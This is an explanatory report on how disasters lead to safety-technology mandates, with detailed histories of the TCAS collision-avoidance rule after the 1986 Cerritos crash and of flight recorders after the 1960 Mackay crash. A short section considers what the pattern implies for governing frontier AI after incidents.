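# When a disaster makes a safety technology compulsory: the historical record and what it implies for AI

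## What does it mean to say a disaster mandated whatever was ready?

Laws require many of the safety devices on aircraft, trains, ships and cars, and legislators passed a good number of those laws after an accident. The historian Edward Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) lists nineteenth-century railroad accidents that led to compulsory safety equipment, and mining accidents that led to workplace rules in the United States and Europe. Some accidents changed institutions instead of machines. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how public grief over the football coach Knute Rockne's death in a 1931 plane crash forced the US Department of Commerce to publish its accident reports, and how a 1935 crash that killed a senator eventually led to an independent Air Safety Board. In 2017, *Recalibrating risk*, by Balleisen,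 Bennear and colleagues, described the link between crises and new regulation as a frequent observation and cited a long literature on it.

A narrower claim about such rules is that a disaster creates the demand for a rule, and the rule then requires whatever engineers have already finished. The economist Milton Friedman gave the general idea its best-known wording in a later preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around." He was writing about economic policy and explaining why unpopular proposals are worth keeping alive.

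### The claim and its two parts

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied American health and transportation policy, developed an account of why this might happen. He described problems, proposed solutions and political circumstances as three largely separate streams. When they meet, they create what he called a window of opportunity for major change. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), a synthesis of later research, stresses that politicians' attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. Once the window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch," so advocates prepare their solutions first and wait for a problem to attach them to. Those who miss the moment have to wait for the next one, according to another line of Kingdon's quoted in Maricopa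 Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

The testable claim is that political demand for action rises for a limited time after a disaster, and the resulting rule tends to require a technology that already exists.

To say a disaster mandated whatever was ready is to claim both that the rule came when it did because of the disaster and that it requires this device rather than another because this device was ready. Either claim can be true without the other. A legislature might act within weeks of a crash but require a device that exists only on paper, so the disaster would explain the timing but readiness would not explain the choice. Or a regulator might require a device because most airlines already carry it, when there has been no recent disaster.

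Dates are the main evidence on timing. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, looks for an event's effects in the following two years, though he allows that some fade sooner and others take much longer to play out. A decision within those two years fits the claim, unless the regulator had already scheduled it before the accident. One explanation for why a finished device is not required until after an accident is the "policy monopoly", a concept from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes it as a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that deal with it. Such an arrangement can prevent policy change for a long time.

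To tell whether a technology was chosen because it was ready, we need to know its state on the day of the disaster. A device can go from prototype to product between the disaster and the compliance deadline, so nearly every required device will look ready if judged at the deadline.

The claim is disputed. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven American financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds no regular pattern of response to crises. Proposals changed substantially on their way through Congress, and the solutions were often new. Financial law may be a poor guide to hardware, since a committee can redraft a clause much faster than engineers can redesign a train's brakes. The claim could well hold for equipment and fail for legislation in general. Cairney also notes that in some crises the old proposals and their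 backers lose their standing altogether, and that politicians often use a window of opportunity to adopt something so vague that officials cannot easily put it into practice.

### Kinds of rule, and the events that prompt them

A *mandate* is a legal requirement to install or use a technology or practice by a set date, such as a city's order that every landlord fit smoke alarms by January 1. To *retrofit* is to fit new equipment to vehicles, ships or systems already in use, as when a garage adds seat belts to a car built without them. Whether a mandate includes retrofits matters because ships and aircraft last for decades, and a rule that covers only new ones leaves the existing fleet unchanged.

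A *design standard* specifies the equipment or construction that people must use. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of an order to install a hazard warning sign with a certain color scheme. A *performance standard* specifies the result and lets people choose how to achieve it. For example, a landlord must keep the bedrooms at 65 degrees in winter but may heat them however he likes.

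The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of regulators and researchers, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) treat them as the ends of a spectrum. In one of their examples, a loose performance standard requires a railroad to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track, which leaves much less to its judgment. The Mercatus Center reports a saying that one author often heard inside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." A performance standard may also be so narrow that only one product can meet it. The US budget office considers it "misleading and inappropriate" to call such a rule a performance standard, as The Regulatory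 Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* notes. To tell whether legislators chose a technology, one therefore has to consider how many products could have satisfied the law at the time, as well as how it was worded.

Disasters tend to push regulators toward design standards, and the report of Coglianese and colleagues' workshop makes the reason fairly clear. Performance standards work best where an inspector can measure the result, for instance with a monitor in a smokestack. Rare catastrophes leave little to measure. A regulator cannot wait to see how many collisions an airline has, and must rely on predictions instead. The report suggests that design standards may be preferable where the risk is high and existing technologies work well. After a disaster the risk is plainly high, and a regulator who wants to name a device will look for one that already works well.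 The report also describes a compromise, the equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the prescribed design if it can show that another method performs comparably.

A *technology-forcing rule* requires something not yet available so that industry will develop it. The standard example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) recounts that the Act set limits on car exhaust that no existing technology could meet and let manufacturers choose the device. By 1981 they had come to favor the three-way catalytic converter. Technology-forcing rules are the plainest counterexample to the claim about choice, because lawmakers adopt them knowing that nothing is ready.

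A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm that moves a known problem to the top of the political agenda. A small example is a child's death at a crossing where parents have asked for a traffic light for years. Kingdon used the term broadly, for symbols that catch on and politicians' personal experiences as well as for disasters. Birkland limits it to events at a definite time and place. He calls an event a *potential* focusing event if it is rare, does harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event will draw until afterward. If only accidents that led to rules count as focusing events, the claim that focusing events lead to rules is true by definition. To test that claim, it is safer to judge accidents by their suddenness and harm, and to include those that led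 to no rules.

### A scale of readiness

Whether a technology "already exists" is usually a matter of degree. The five steps below are this report's own scale for comparing cases, and no regulator or standards body uses them. The example is an imaginary stove that turns itself off when a pan boils dry.

| Step | What exists | The stove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | A description of how the device would work | An engineer's sketch |
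| 2. Working prototype | At least one device that works in trials | One modified stove in a laboratory |
| 3. Written and tested specification | A document from which any competent manufacturer could build the device, with test results behind it | Published requirements for the sensor and the cut-off time |
| 4. Certified product on sale | A device that an authority has approved and customers can buy | An approved model in the shops |
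| 5. Product in routine service | Daily use by ordinary people, with a record of failures and false alarms | Thousands of kitchens and several years of repair data |

When only an idea or a prototype exists, a legislator can set a goal or pay for research. Once there is a tested specification, a law can cite it and set a deadline. "Ready" therefore means the third step or higher, and "unfinished" means anything below it. That line is debatable, because a stricter definition could require a certified product, and cases where the technology had a good specification but no product would then count as unfinished. The difference between the fourth and fifth steps also matters, because some faults appear only when tired, hurried or careless people use a device every day.

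A technology can be ready for one setting but not another. A brake that works daily on a city metro may be only a prototype for mile-long freight trains. The steps also measure only technical readiness, whereas Cairney describes a solution that can pass through a window as "technically and politically feasible." A device can be in routine service for years while the firms that would have to buy it successfully resist a mandate. Governments sometimes get around this resistance by importing a solution that another country has already debated and adopted, though Cairney warns that imported policies often take hold unevenly.

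### Four outcomes and two counterfactuals

When a government does act on a dangerous technology after a disaster, there are four possible outcomes.

- It requires a technology that is ready. After two airplanes collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), cockpit equipment that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend.
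- It requires the cheaper of several ready technologies. Britain did so with the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches it too fast.
- It requires an unfinished technology and sets a deadline. In 2008 Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control (PTC), a family of systems that stop a train before a collision, an overspeed derailment or entry into a work zone.
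- It stops the activity. A *grounding order* or *moratorium* is an official order to stop until stated conditions are met, such as the orders that kept Boeing's 737 MAX out of the air from 2019.

The claim predicts that after a disaster, governments will require a technology that was already ready. Choosing the cheapest of several ready technologies also fits, but in that case readiness only limited the options, and the choice among them depended on cost. Requiring an unfinished technology counts against the claim. An order to stop the activity is harder to classify. It fits the claim in that no device was ready and none became compulsory, but the government could still act because an order to stop requires no engineering.

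A recent disaster may not have led to a mandate yet. The Air Current reports that after the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended for the first time that the FAA require ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The Board investigates accidents and the FAA writes the rules, so the recommendation shows which technology was available but is not yet a mandate.

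Many disasters lead to no rule at all. Having a technology ready may be necessary for a mandate, but it is clearly not sufficient. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Stockpiles of protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and better air filtration were all available as defenses against the next pandemic, but according to the post, societies have done surprisingly little with them.

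Even a case that fits the claim perfectly leaves open whether the rule would have come anyway and whether a different technology would have been chosen later. If a regulator had already published a draft, or if other countries adopted the same rule with no accident to prompt them, the disaster may have done little more than bring the rule forward by a year or two. To judge the second, one needs to know which rival technologies engineers were working on at the time, how far along they were, and what the countries that waited ended up buying.

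The answers affect how much we can attribute to a disaster. If a rule requiring the same device was coming anyway, the accident added some years of protection. If a delay of five years would have brought a better device, the early mandate had a drawback, which grows if the first device becomes hard to replace. *Entrenchment* is the persistence of a required technology after better ones exist, because of its installed base, written standards and the cost of switching. Nobody can answer either question with certainty, because nobody can rerun the history without the accident, but comparisons between countries and records from before the accident can make some answers much more likely than others.

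### Why this matters for AI

Several proposals for governing AI already draw on this history. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses the FAA's practice of writing rules after accidents as one of its models, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates among the conditions for an AI incident to produce an effective response. If the claim about choice holds for AI, what governments require of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) after a serious incident will depend heavily on which safety methods are past the prototype stage by then. Some existing mandates need little new engineering. California's SB 53, for example, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert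 a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A rule requiring a particular safeguard inside the model would need a safeguard that works. The analogy with aviation may also fail earlier, when investigators try to establish the cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts air crash investigators, who can usually find out exactly what went wrong, with AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model did something unexpected. A regulator could therefore have a finished safety method available and still not know whether it would have prevented the incident.

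## Why did Cerritos lead to a collision-avoidance rule when earlier midairs had not?

On August 31, 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 flying from Tijuana to Los Angeles collided with a small Piper airplane at about 6,500 feet over the suburb of Cerritos. The crash killed all 67 people in the two aircraft and 15 on the ground. Sixteen months later, Congress passed a law requiring airliners to carry the collision-avoidance system TCAS.

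Two earlier American collisions had killed more people without leading to any such law. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. In 1978 a Boeing 727 descending toward San Diego hit a climbing Cessna 172, killing 144. The San Diego collision closely resembled Cerritos, since both involved an airliner coming in to land and a private airplane over a Southern California city. If the size or kind of disaster had determined when the rule was adopted, it should have come soon after 1978.

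| Collision | Deaths | Collision-avoidance equipment at the time | Readiness | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | 128 | None | Idea at most | Airlines began research |
| San Diego, 1978 | 144 | Experimental units of BCAS, the forerunner of TCAS | Working prototype | The FAA sped up development |
| Cerritos, 1986 | 82 | TCAS, with a published specification and trials on an airliner | Written and tested specification | A mandate |

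### Three decades of development

After the 1956 Grand Canyon collision, regulators had no collision-warning device to require. *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, dates the industry's first concerted effort to build one to that collision. In 1955, only 2 of the country's 20 en route control centers had radar, and most airliners flew under visual flight rules, which left pilots to look out for one another.

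Engineers first tried to detect other aircraft without any cooperation from them. According to a 2011 FAA booklet, this failed because two aircraft on a collision course need a reliable radio link to settle which climbs and which descends, and a device that works alone has no such link. The early work did produce one lasting idea, which was to measure danger by the time left before the aircraft meet instead of the distance between them. The FAA credits it to John Morrell of Bendix.

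By the early 1970s several manufacturers had devices that exchanged signals and worked in staged encounters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had been asking since 1969 for such devices to be required. The FAA evaluated three systems between 1971 and 1975 and rejected them. They would have sounded so many unnecessary alarms in the crowded airspace around airports that pilots would have stopped trusting them. They also protected an airliner only from aircraft that carried the same equipment. Harman points out in *TCAS*, a 1989 article from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that private owners had little reason to buy a device that made them visible to airliners and showed them nothing in return. If Congress had acted on the NTSB's advice at once, it would have had to choose among systems with these faults.

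The solution was to use the transponders that most aircraft already had. A transponder is a small radio that answers a radar signal from the ground with a coded reply, which helps controllers track the aircraft. The Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), first demonstrated in 1974, sent the signal from another airplane instead. An airliner with BCAS could detect any aircraft with a working transponder, even if no one else had bought BCAS. But the system caused too much radio interference in busy airspace, and fixing this required expensive ground equipment.

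Some experts doubted that the principle could work. The transponder's signal format dated from just after World War II, and its designers had meant it for ground radar. A signal sent between two aircraft also bounces off the ground or the sea, and the echo garbles the original. Lincoln Laboratory, which joined the work in 1975, flew two instrumented aircraft on slowly diverging paths over cities, forests, deserts and frozen lakes, and detected echoes over all of them. Over a calm sea near Cape Cod, the echo was sometimes stronger than the direct signal. Part of the laboratory's solution was to rely on an antenna on top of the fuselage, which picks up less from below.

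The San Diego collision happened during this work, when units were running in test aircraft but manufacturers had no specification to follow. The FAA asked whether the device would have prevented the crash. Engineers had some reason to doubt it, because the jet had been above the Cessna, whose antenna was on its belly, so both fuselages would have blocked the signals. They put an experimental unit on a Boeing 727, leased a Cessna 172 and repeatedly re-enacted the encounter near Boston. The jet's equipment tracked the Cessna every time, in one run for more than two minutes before the closest approach.

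Harman also gives a reason for the delay that has little to do with engineering. After San Diego, people feared that midair collisions were becoming more common, but the collision rate fell. He thinks that if it had risen, the country might have turned to TCAS many years earlier. If he is right, lack of readiness was not an absolute barrier in 1978, and enough pressure might have forced a less refined device into service.

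In June 1981, FAA administrator J. Lynn Helms announced that the agency would concentrate on TCAS, an improved BCAS that could handle dense traffic and needed no ground equipment. He said the agency would first "crawl with TCAS", then walk, jog and run. Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype on scheduled flights for about 900 hours in 1981 and 1982, with the display hidden from the pilots. In 1983, a joint committee of government and industry published the first specification for TCAS II, the version for airliners.

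At the time of the Cerritos collision in 1986, manufacturers had a document to build from and the FAA had data from real airline flights. But no company had a product on sale yet, and Piedmont's pilots could not use the display on scheduled flights until March 1987. TCAS had therefore barely reached the third step on the readiness scale, a written and tested specification, and by early 1989 engineers had drafted a sixth set of changes to that specification. If the standard is the stricter one of a certified product, TCAS was still unfinished in 1986.

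### How TCAS works

About once a second, a TCAS unit transmits a signal that prompts nearby transponders to reply, and it calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply. If the transponder reports altitude, the reply also includes the altitude measured by that aircraft's own instruments. A direction-finding antenna gives an approximate bearing, which helps the pilot know where to look. TCAS II only advises pilots to climb, descend, or limit a climb or descent they have already begun, because advising a left or right turn would require a much more accurate bearing. A planned version, TCAS III, was meant to provide that accuracy.

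From successive replies the computer works out how quickly the range is shrinking. It then estimates the time left, on the assumption that neither aircraft changes course or speed:

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots would collide in 36 seconds. The San Diego aircraft closed at only 75 knots, which would leave 144 seconds from the same distance. An alarm set to a fixed distance would therefore be too late for fast encounters or far too early for slow ones.

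TCAS II first issues a *traffic advisory*, which alerts the pilots to the other aircraft and shows its position, typically about 40 seconds before the closest approach. A *resolution advisory* tells them how to avoid it, typically about 25 seconds before, which leaves time for the pilot to react, the airplane to start climbing or descending, and enough vertical distance to build up. In the example, the traffic advisory is already on at 36 seconds. The resolution advisory follows about 11 seconds later, when the aircraft are a little over 2 miles apart, or slightly sooner because the designers added a margin of 0.3 nautical miles for acceleration and measurement error. The computer applies a similar test to altitude, so an aircraft passing far above or below does not set off the alarm. In the trials of the 1980s, pilots got about one traffic advisory every 2 flight hours and one resolution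 advisory every 30.

The computer first compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest approach, then chooses the gentlest maneuver in that direction that gives enough room. In an example from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the required gap is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Stopping the climb would leave less than 400 feet, but descending at either 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS advises the slower descent.

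If both aircraft have TCAS, their units must coordinate. They do this through a newer kind of transponder, called Mode S, which has a unique address and can carry messages. The unit on the aircraft with the lower address selects a direction first and sends the other a message meaning "do not climb" or "do not descend." The second unit must then select the opposite direction. The designs of the 1950s lacked this link.

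### From the crash to the mandate

On September 19, 1986, less than three weeks after Cerritos, FAA administrator Donald Engen told reporters that collision-avoidance technology was ready and that the agency would require it on large airliners. "We're going to force the issue," he said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*, the FAA expected the order to cover about 3,000 aircraft at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or up to $300 million. Until then, the agency had spent more than $50 million on research and development but had left manufacturers and airlines to introduce the system voluntarily.

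An FAA official who asked not to be named told the newspaper that the voluntary policy had failed because no company had taken the initiative to develop and sell a product. Although a specification existed, manufacturers could not count on orders while TCAS was optional, and airlines that wanted it had nothing to buy. The announcement probably did more to end this deadlock than further research would have.

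How much Cerritos contributed to the decision is less clear. The newspaper described the FAA as motivated "in part" by the collision. After a commuter airliner and a private airplane collided near San Luis Obispo, California, in 1984, the NTSB had already recommended that the FAA finish TCAS quickly and require it once available. Three more midair collisions, in Utah, Missouri and Florida, killed another 20 people in the first five months of 1987. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1987), a letter to the FAA dated July 27, discusses all three alongside Cerritos and repeats both earlier recommendations. Congress therefore voted after a run of accidents, and the law cites the number of near collisions as the reason to act.

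The FAA proposed a rule in August 1987 that would have given large airliners three years to comply. Congress then turned much of the proposal into law on December 30. The law gave the FAA 18 months to finish certifying TCAS II and gave airlines another 30 months to install it on every passenger airliner with more than 30 seats, so the final deadline was December 30, 1991. Congress thus chose the technology as well as the goal, but manufacturers still had considerable freedom in how they built it, as long as their units met minimum standards and could coordinate with other manufacturers' units.

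The law had its greatest effect on the schedule. The FAA received 70 comments on its proposal, and half raised concerns about the time allowed. Twelve asked for four to seven years. Foreign commenters objected that the United States was acting alone before an international standard existed. The FAA replied in its final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), published on January 10, that it had no power to set a later date than the law allowed.

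The rule also required turbine-powered commuter aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to carry TCAS I, a simpler device that gives traffic advisories but no advice on how to maneuver. The FAA considered the underlying technology fully developed, but it admitted that it had approved no TCAS I design and that no manufacturer had built a unit. The device required for large aircraft, by contrast, was nearly finished. The FAA accommodated this difference mainly by giving the commuter aircraft a longer deadline. It allowed six years, until February 1995, instead of the five it had proposed, and later moved the date to the end of 1995.

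In February 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment warned Congress about the schedule for TCAS II. It thought the system worked well and saw no reason to delay the start, but no more than two airliners with TCAS II had ever flown at once. Nobody could know how pilots, controllers and hundreds of units would affect one another until they were all in use. The airlines had good reason to delay buying the equipment, and under their plans the share of the fleet with TCAS could jump from under 10 percent to over 80 percent within a year. If a fault appeared then, they would have to modify almost every airplane. The office also found that installing the equipment would take about 1,000 additional technicians, who were already scarce, and that some airlines planned to seek exemptions from other maintenance, including modifications to aging aircraft.

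The office had in mind a precedent from December 1974, when the FAA, after several airliners had flown into the ground, gave airlines one year to install a device that warns of approaching terrain. Early units sounded so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in them. The FAA extended the deadline by six months, and some airlines did not comply until the end of 1976. Even so, the rate of crashes into terrain fell sharply, and the office judged that the benefits had outweighed the problems. For TCAS, it proposed a longer deadline, but with 600 to 1,200 aircraft carrying the system by the end of 1990 so that engineers could study the results.

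Congress extended the deadline to the end of 1993. Airlines began full-time use of the system in June 1990, and large-scale monitoring soon revealed problems that the trials had missed. Earlier studies had concluded that an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet up or down in 90 percent of cases. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much farther, which disrupted air traffic control. A 1993 revision reduced unnecessary alarms. A larger revision, version 7.0, followed in 1997 to reduce them further and keep aircraft closer to their assigned altitudes.

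### Would TCAS have prevented Cerritos?

The NTSB believed that TCAS on the DC-9 would have prevented the collision if the Piper had also carried a Mode C transponder, which reports altitude. The Piper's transponder lacked this feature. TCAS would still have detected the Piper and shown the DC-9's crew its range and bearing, but without altitude data to show whether the Piper was above or below them, it could not have issued an instruction to climb or descend.

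The crew would then have had to find the Piper by eye. A warning that gives a direction makes this easier, and Harman expected it to improve visual separation considerably. But a small airplane is hard to spot, and the NTSB judged looking out of the window to be an inadequate defense in all four of the collisions it reviewed. TCAS alone might have saved the DC-9, but nobody can be confident that it would have. The Cessna in the 1978 San Diego collision did report its altitude, so a finished TCAS would have been more useful there than at Cerritos, the accident that led to the mandate.

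Many aircraft, like the Piper, did not report their altitude. Harman cites a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft in a close encounter would have a transponder 92 percent of the time but would report its altitude only 61 percent of the time. In nearly a third of encounters, therefore, an airliner with TCAS would have received only a traffic advisory. The airlines could not solve this by spending more on their own equipment, because the missing equipment had to be installed in other people's aircraft. Congress stated in the 1987 law that TCAS would succeed only to the extent that other aircraft reported their altitude, and told the FAA to require more of them to do so.

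The FAA issued that rule in June 1988, well before airlines had to install TCAS. It required Mode C in and above the controlled zones around busy airports, within 30 miles of the busiest of those zones, and everywhere above 10,000 feet. The zone around Los Angeles already required Mode C at the time of the Cerritos collision in 1986, but the Piper's pilot had entered it without the equipment or permission from controllers. A stricter rule for the zone itself might have made no difference to a pilot who strayed into it. The 30-mile provision covered nearly everyone flying nearby, whether or not they meant to enter the zone, including a pilot who took off from Torrance, as he had.

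The main alternative to TCAS also required altitude reporting. It was a computer alarm on the ground that would warn controllers when an unidentified airplane came close to an airliner. The NTSB thought that such an alarm would probably have prevented the Cerritos, Utah and Missouri collisions, again assuming that both aircraft had Mode C. The FAA was testing a version at its Houston en route center, but it did not expect to have one for the radar rooms that handle traffic near airports until the late 1990s. The NTSB wanted both TCAS and the alarm, and urged the FAA to add the alarm to its existing computers in the meantime. Of the equipment that might have prevented Cerritos, only the Mode C transponder was already in routine service, and it was the first item the FAA required after the crash.

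### The effect on collisions, and Überlingen

Estimates of the benefit come mostly from simulation, because real collisions are too rare to measure it directly. Katz and colleagues cite modeling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter*, a bulletin from the European air traffic organization in the early 2000s, gives a factor of 25 for the second case. The FAA's safety study found that TCAS would cause some near collisions but reduce the total by more than 90 percent.

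Worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the rate of midair collisions fell nearly a hundredfold, to about one in every 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues consider TCAS an important contributor since the mid-1990s, but it cannot explain the whole decline. The rate was already falling before any airline had the system, and better radar and controller alarms were improving safety at the same time.

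The large reduction depends on both crews obeying, and American designers had argued for years over whether pilots should have a choice. The airlines' trade association at first wanted pilots to follow every advisory. Pilots generally wanted some discretion, because they sometimes had information the computer lacked, for example that a climbing airplane below them was about to level off. The standards eventually let pilots disregard an advisory if they had additional information, such as a clear view of the other aircraft.

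On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried TCAS. It issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, which would have separated them. But a controller had told the Russian crew to descend, and they followed him, so both aircraft descended.

TCAS can reverse its advice partway through an encounter, and here it should have advised the cargo crew to climb instead. It failed to do so because version 7.0 would not reverse an advisory while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, which is likely when one crew does the opposite of what TCAS advises, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012). The same flaw had contributed to a near collision in Japan in 2001. Engineers had identified it in 2000, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk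 due to TCAS safety issues* (2010).

Version 7.1, which the standards bodies approved in 2008, made reversals possible in this situation. It also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed," which had led some pilots to maneuver the wrong way because they misread it, with "level off." FlightGlobal reported an analysis that put the combined risk from the two faults at one midair collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment failures. Version 7.1 did not become compulsory in Europe until December 1, 2015, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). That was 13 years after Überlingen and 15 years after engineers first identified the flaw.

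## Why did flight recorders have to wait for an unexplained crash?

An airliner today carries two recorders, often called black boxes. The flight data recorder stores instrument readings such as altitude and airspeed, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation and other sounds in the cockpit.

A flight recorder does nothing for anyone on the flight. It helps investigators explain a crash, and later passengers benefit if the explanation leads someone to change a part, a procedure or a rule. TCAS, by contrast, can save the people aboard the aircraft that carries it, and an emergency locator transmitter, a radio beacon that guides rescuers to a wreck, may save a survivor. Recorders were adopted slowly in large part because they explain harm rather than prevent it, and regulators find that kind of benefit hard to count. In Australia, seven years passed between the first proposal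 for a cockpit voice recorder and the decision to require one.

### Warren's recorder and its critics

In 1953 and 1954 several Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and left investigators little but scattered wreckage. David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, attended a meeting where dozens of specialists offered explanations that nobody could test. He had recently seen a pocket dictating machine that recorded on steel wire, and he thought one in the cockpit might have preserved the pilots' last words. In *The ARL ‘Black Box’ Flight Recorder*, Sear (2001) used the laboratory's files and interviews with people on both sides to reconstruct what happened next.

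Warren's memorandum of April 1954 proposed recording only voices. A loop of steel wire would pass an erasing head and then a recording head every two minutes, so it would always hold the last two minutes of conversation. A crash would switch the recorder off. Warren expected pilots to object, and pointed out that after a normal landing the device would erase everything from the flight while the aircraft taxied in. He added instrument readings to the design in late 1955. By early 1958 a Melbourne instrument maker, Tych Mirfield, had built a unit that held four hours of speech and the readings of eight instruments. Mirfield had asked for £1,000 but got £600, because anything more needed approval from a head office that had shown no interest.

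The civil aviation department, the air force and the pilots' federation dismissed this prototype for quite different reasons, though popular accounts such as Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* quote their dismissals together.

Peter Langford of the Department of Civil Aviation wrote in July 1958 that the instrument had "little immediate use in civil aircraft." He was comparing it with a new American rule, which required a record of instrument readings but not of voices. In the next paragraph, which popular accounts leave out, he offered to arrange trials once the laboratory had a version suitable for aircraft, but said the department could not contribute money because it was already spending heavily on metal fatigue research. Decades later he told Sear that the department was responsible only for safety, and that a recorder did nothing to prevent a crash. He also recalled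 that the department had once required equipment that then failed, and had reversed the decision at great expense to the airlines.

The air force's scientific adviser replied that the rewards would be too small even if the recorder solved most otherwise unexplainable accidents. He joked that it would "yield more expletives than explanations," and added that the air force accepted the loss of aircraft as a risk with a predictable cost.

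The pilots' best-known objection, that a recorder might become "a spy flying alongside," dates from December 1960, so it cannot have been a response to the 1958 prototype. The pilots accepted recorders for investigating accidents that killed the crew, but feared that airlines and courts would use the recordings against surviving crews. By March 1961 their federation supported recorders in principle. The privacy dispute lasted much longer, and in 1984 Australia barred the use of voice recordings in criminal cases against crew members.

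Commercial firms were no more willing. The electronics company EMI took over the project at the end of 1958 and gave it back six months later, because the costs looked at least as large as the likely profit. Another firm declined because the department had no requirement for recorders, but the department would not write one until it saw equipment that could meet it. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, faced much the same deadlock in the 1980s. In October 1959 the laboratory told the British government that it had stopped pursuing the project.

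### Mackay and the Australian rule

On June 10, 1960, a Trans Australia Airlines Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people aboard. A board of inquiry under Justice John Spicer considered pilot misjudgment, faulty instruments and a sudden emergency in the cockpit, but could not choose among them. Campbell, in *Developments in Flight Recorder Equipment and Analysis*, quotes the board's comment that a record of the pilots' conversation and the instrument readings would "no doubt" have been enlightening.

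The department's lawyer told the inquiry that the department had been working on such a unit since 1955. Warren was furious, and wrote to his chief that hardly anyone had been working on it, because there was no money or definite requirement for it. In December 1960 the board recommended further research to develop a recorder. The minister for civil aviation accepted the recommendation, and in March 1961 announced that airliners would have to carry recorders by January 1963.

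An unexplained crash had not been enough on its own to make recorders compulsory. In June 1950 a DC-4 airliner crashed near York, Western Australia, also killing 29 people. Investigators never firmly established why, and no recorder rule followed. By 1960 Spicer's board could point to a working prototype in Melbourne, and American jets were already carrying data recorders. But the lack of an explanation probably did matter. When investigators know the cause of a crash, they can recommend a remedy, such as a stronger part or a new procedure. At Mackay they did not know the cause, so the obvious request was for better evidence next time.

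Accounts of when the recorders became compulsory disagree, mainly because they refer to different stages and to different recorders.

| Rule | Adopted | First deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, data | August 1957 | July 1958 | Applied to large airplanes certified to fly above 25,000 feet |
| Australia, voice and data | Announced March 1961 | January 1, 1963 | Extended to January 1, 1965, and later again for voice recorders |
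| United States, voice | June 1964 | July 1, 1966, for turbine aircraft | Postponed for large turbine aircraft |

Australia was therefore the first country to require voice recorders, but not the first to require data recorders. Its airlines also took much longer to comply than the 1963 date suggests. Campbell reports that a Viscount that crashed near Winton, Queensland, in September 1966 still had no recorder. *The Black Box*, an account by Warren and his colleague Ken Fraser, says the difficulties ended in 1967.

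### Who got the orders

The Australian rule required what Warren's device did, but the airlines bought American equipment. In September 1961 the two main domestic airlines jointly ordered 70 units from United Data Control, at £2,500 per data recorder and £1,750 per voice recorder. *The Black Box* refers vaguely to a decision to ask an American company to develop a voice recorder. Sear shows that the airlines placed the order, though other writers have blamed the department. One of the airlines, Ansett-ANA, owned the American firm's Australian agent and persuaded its competitor to buy the same model.

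The department still influenced the choice by insisting on a separate channel for each of four microphones, which a tape with several tracks could provide but a single steel wire could not. At a meeting in April 1961, several airlines were interested in waiting until they could judge the Australian unit. The head of the department replied that he did not expect the unit to be in production by the deadline, and that the matter was too urgent for an extension.

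He was right about the Australian unit, which did not make its first full test flight until March 1962. But the American voice recorder failed so often that the department had to extend the deadline after all, by more than three years. By the readiness scale, the data recorder was already in routine service when Australia required it, but the voice recorder was still a prototype.

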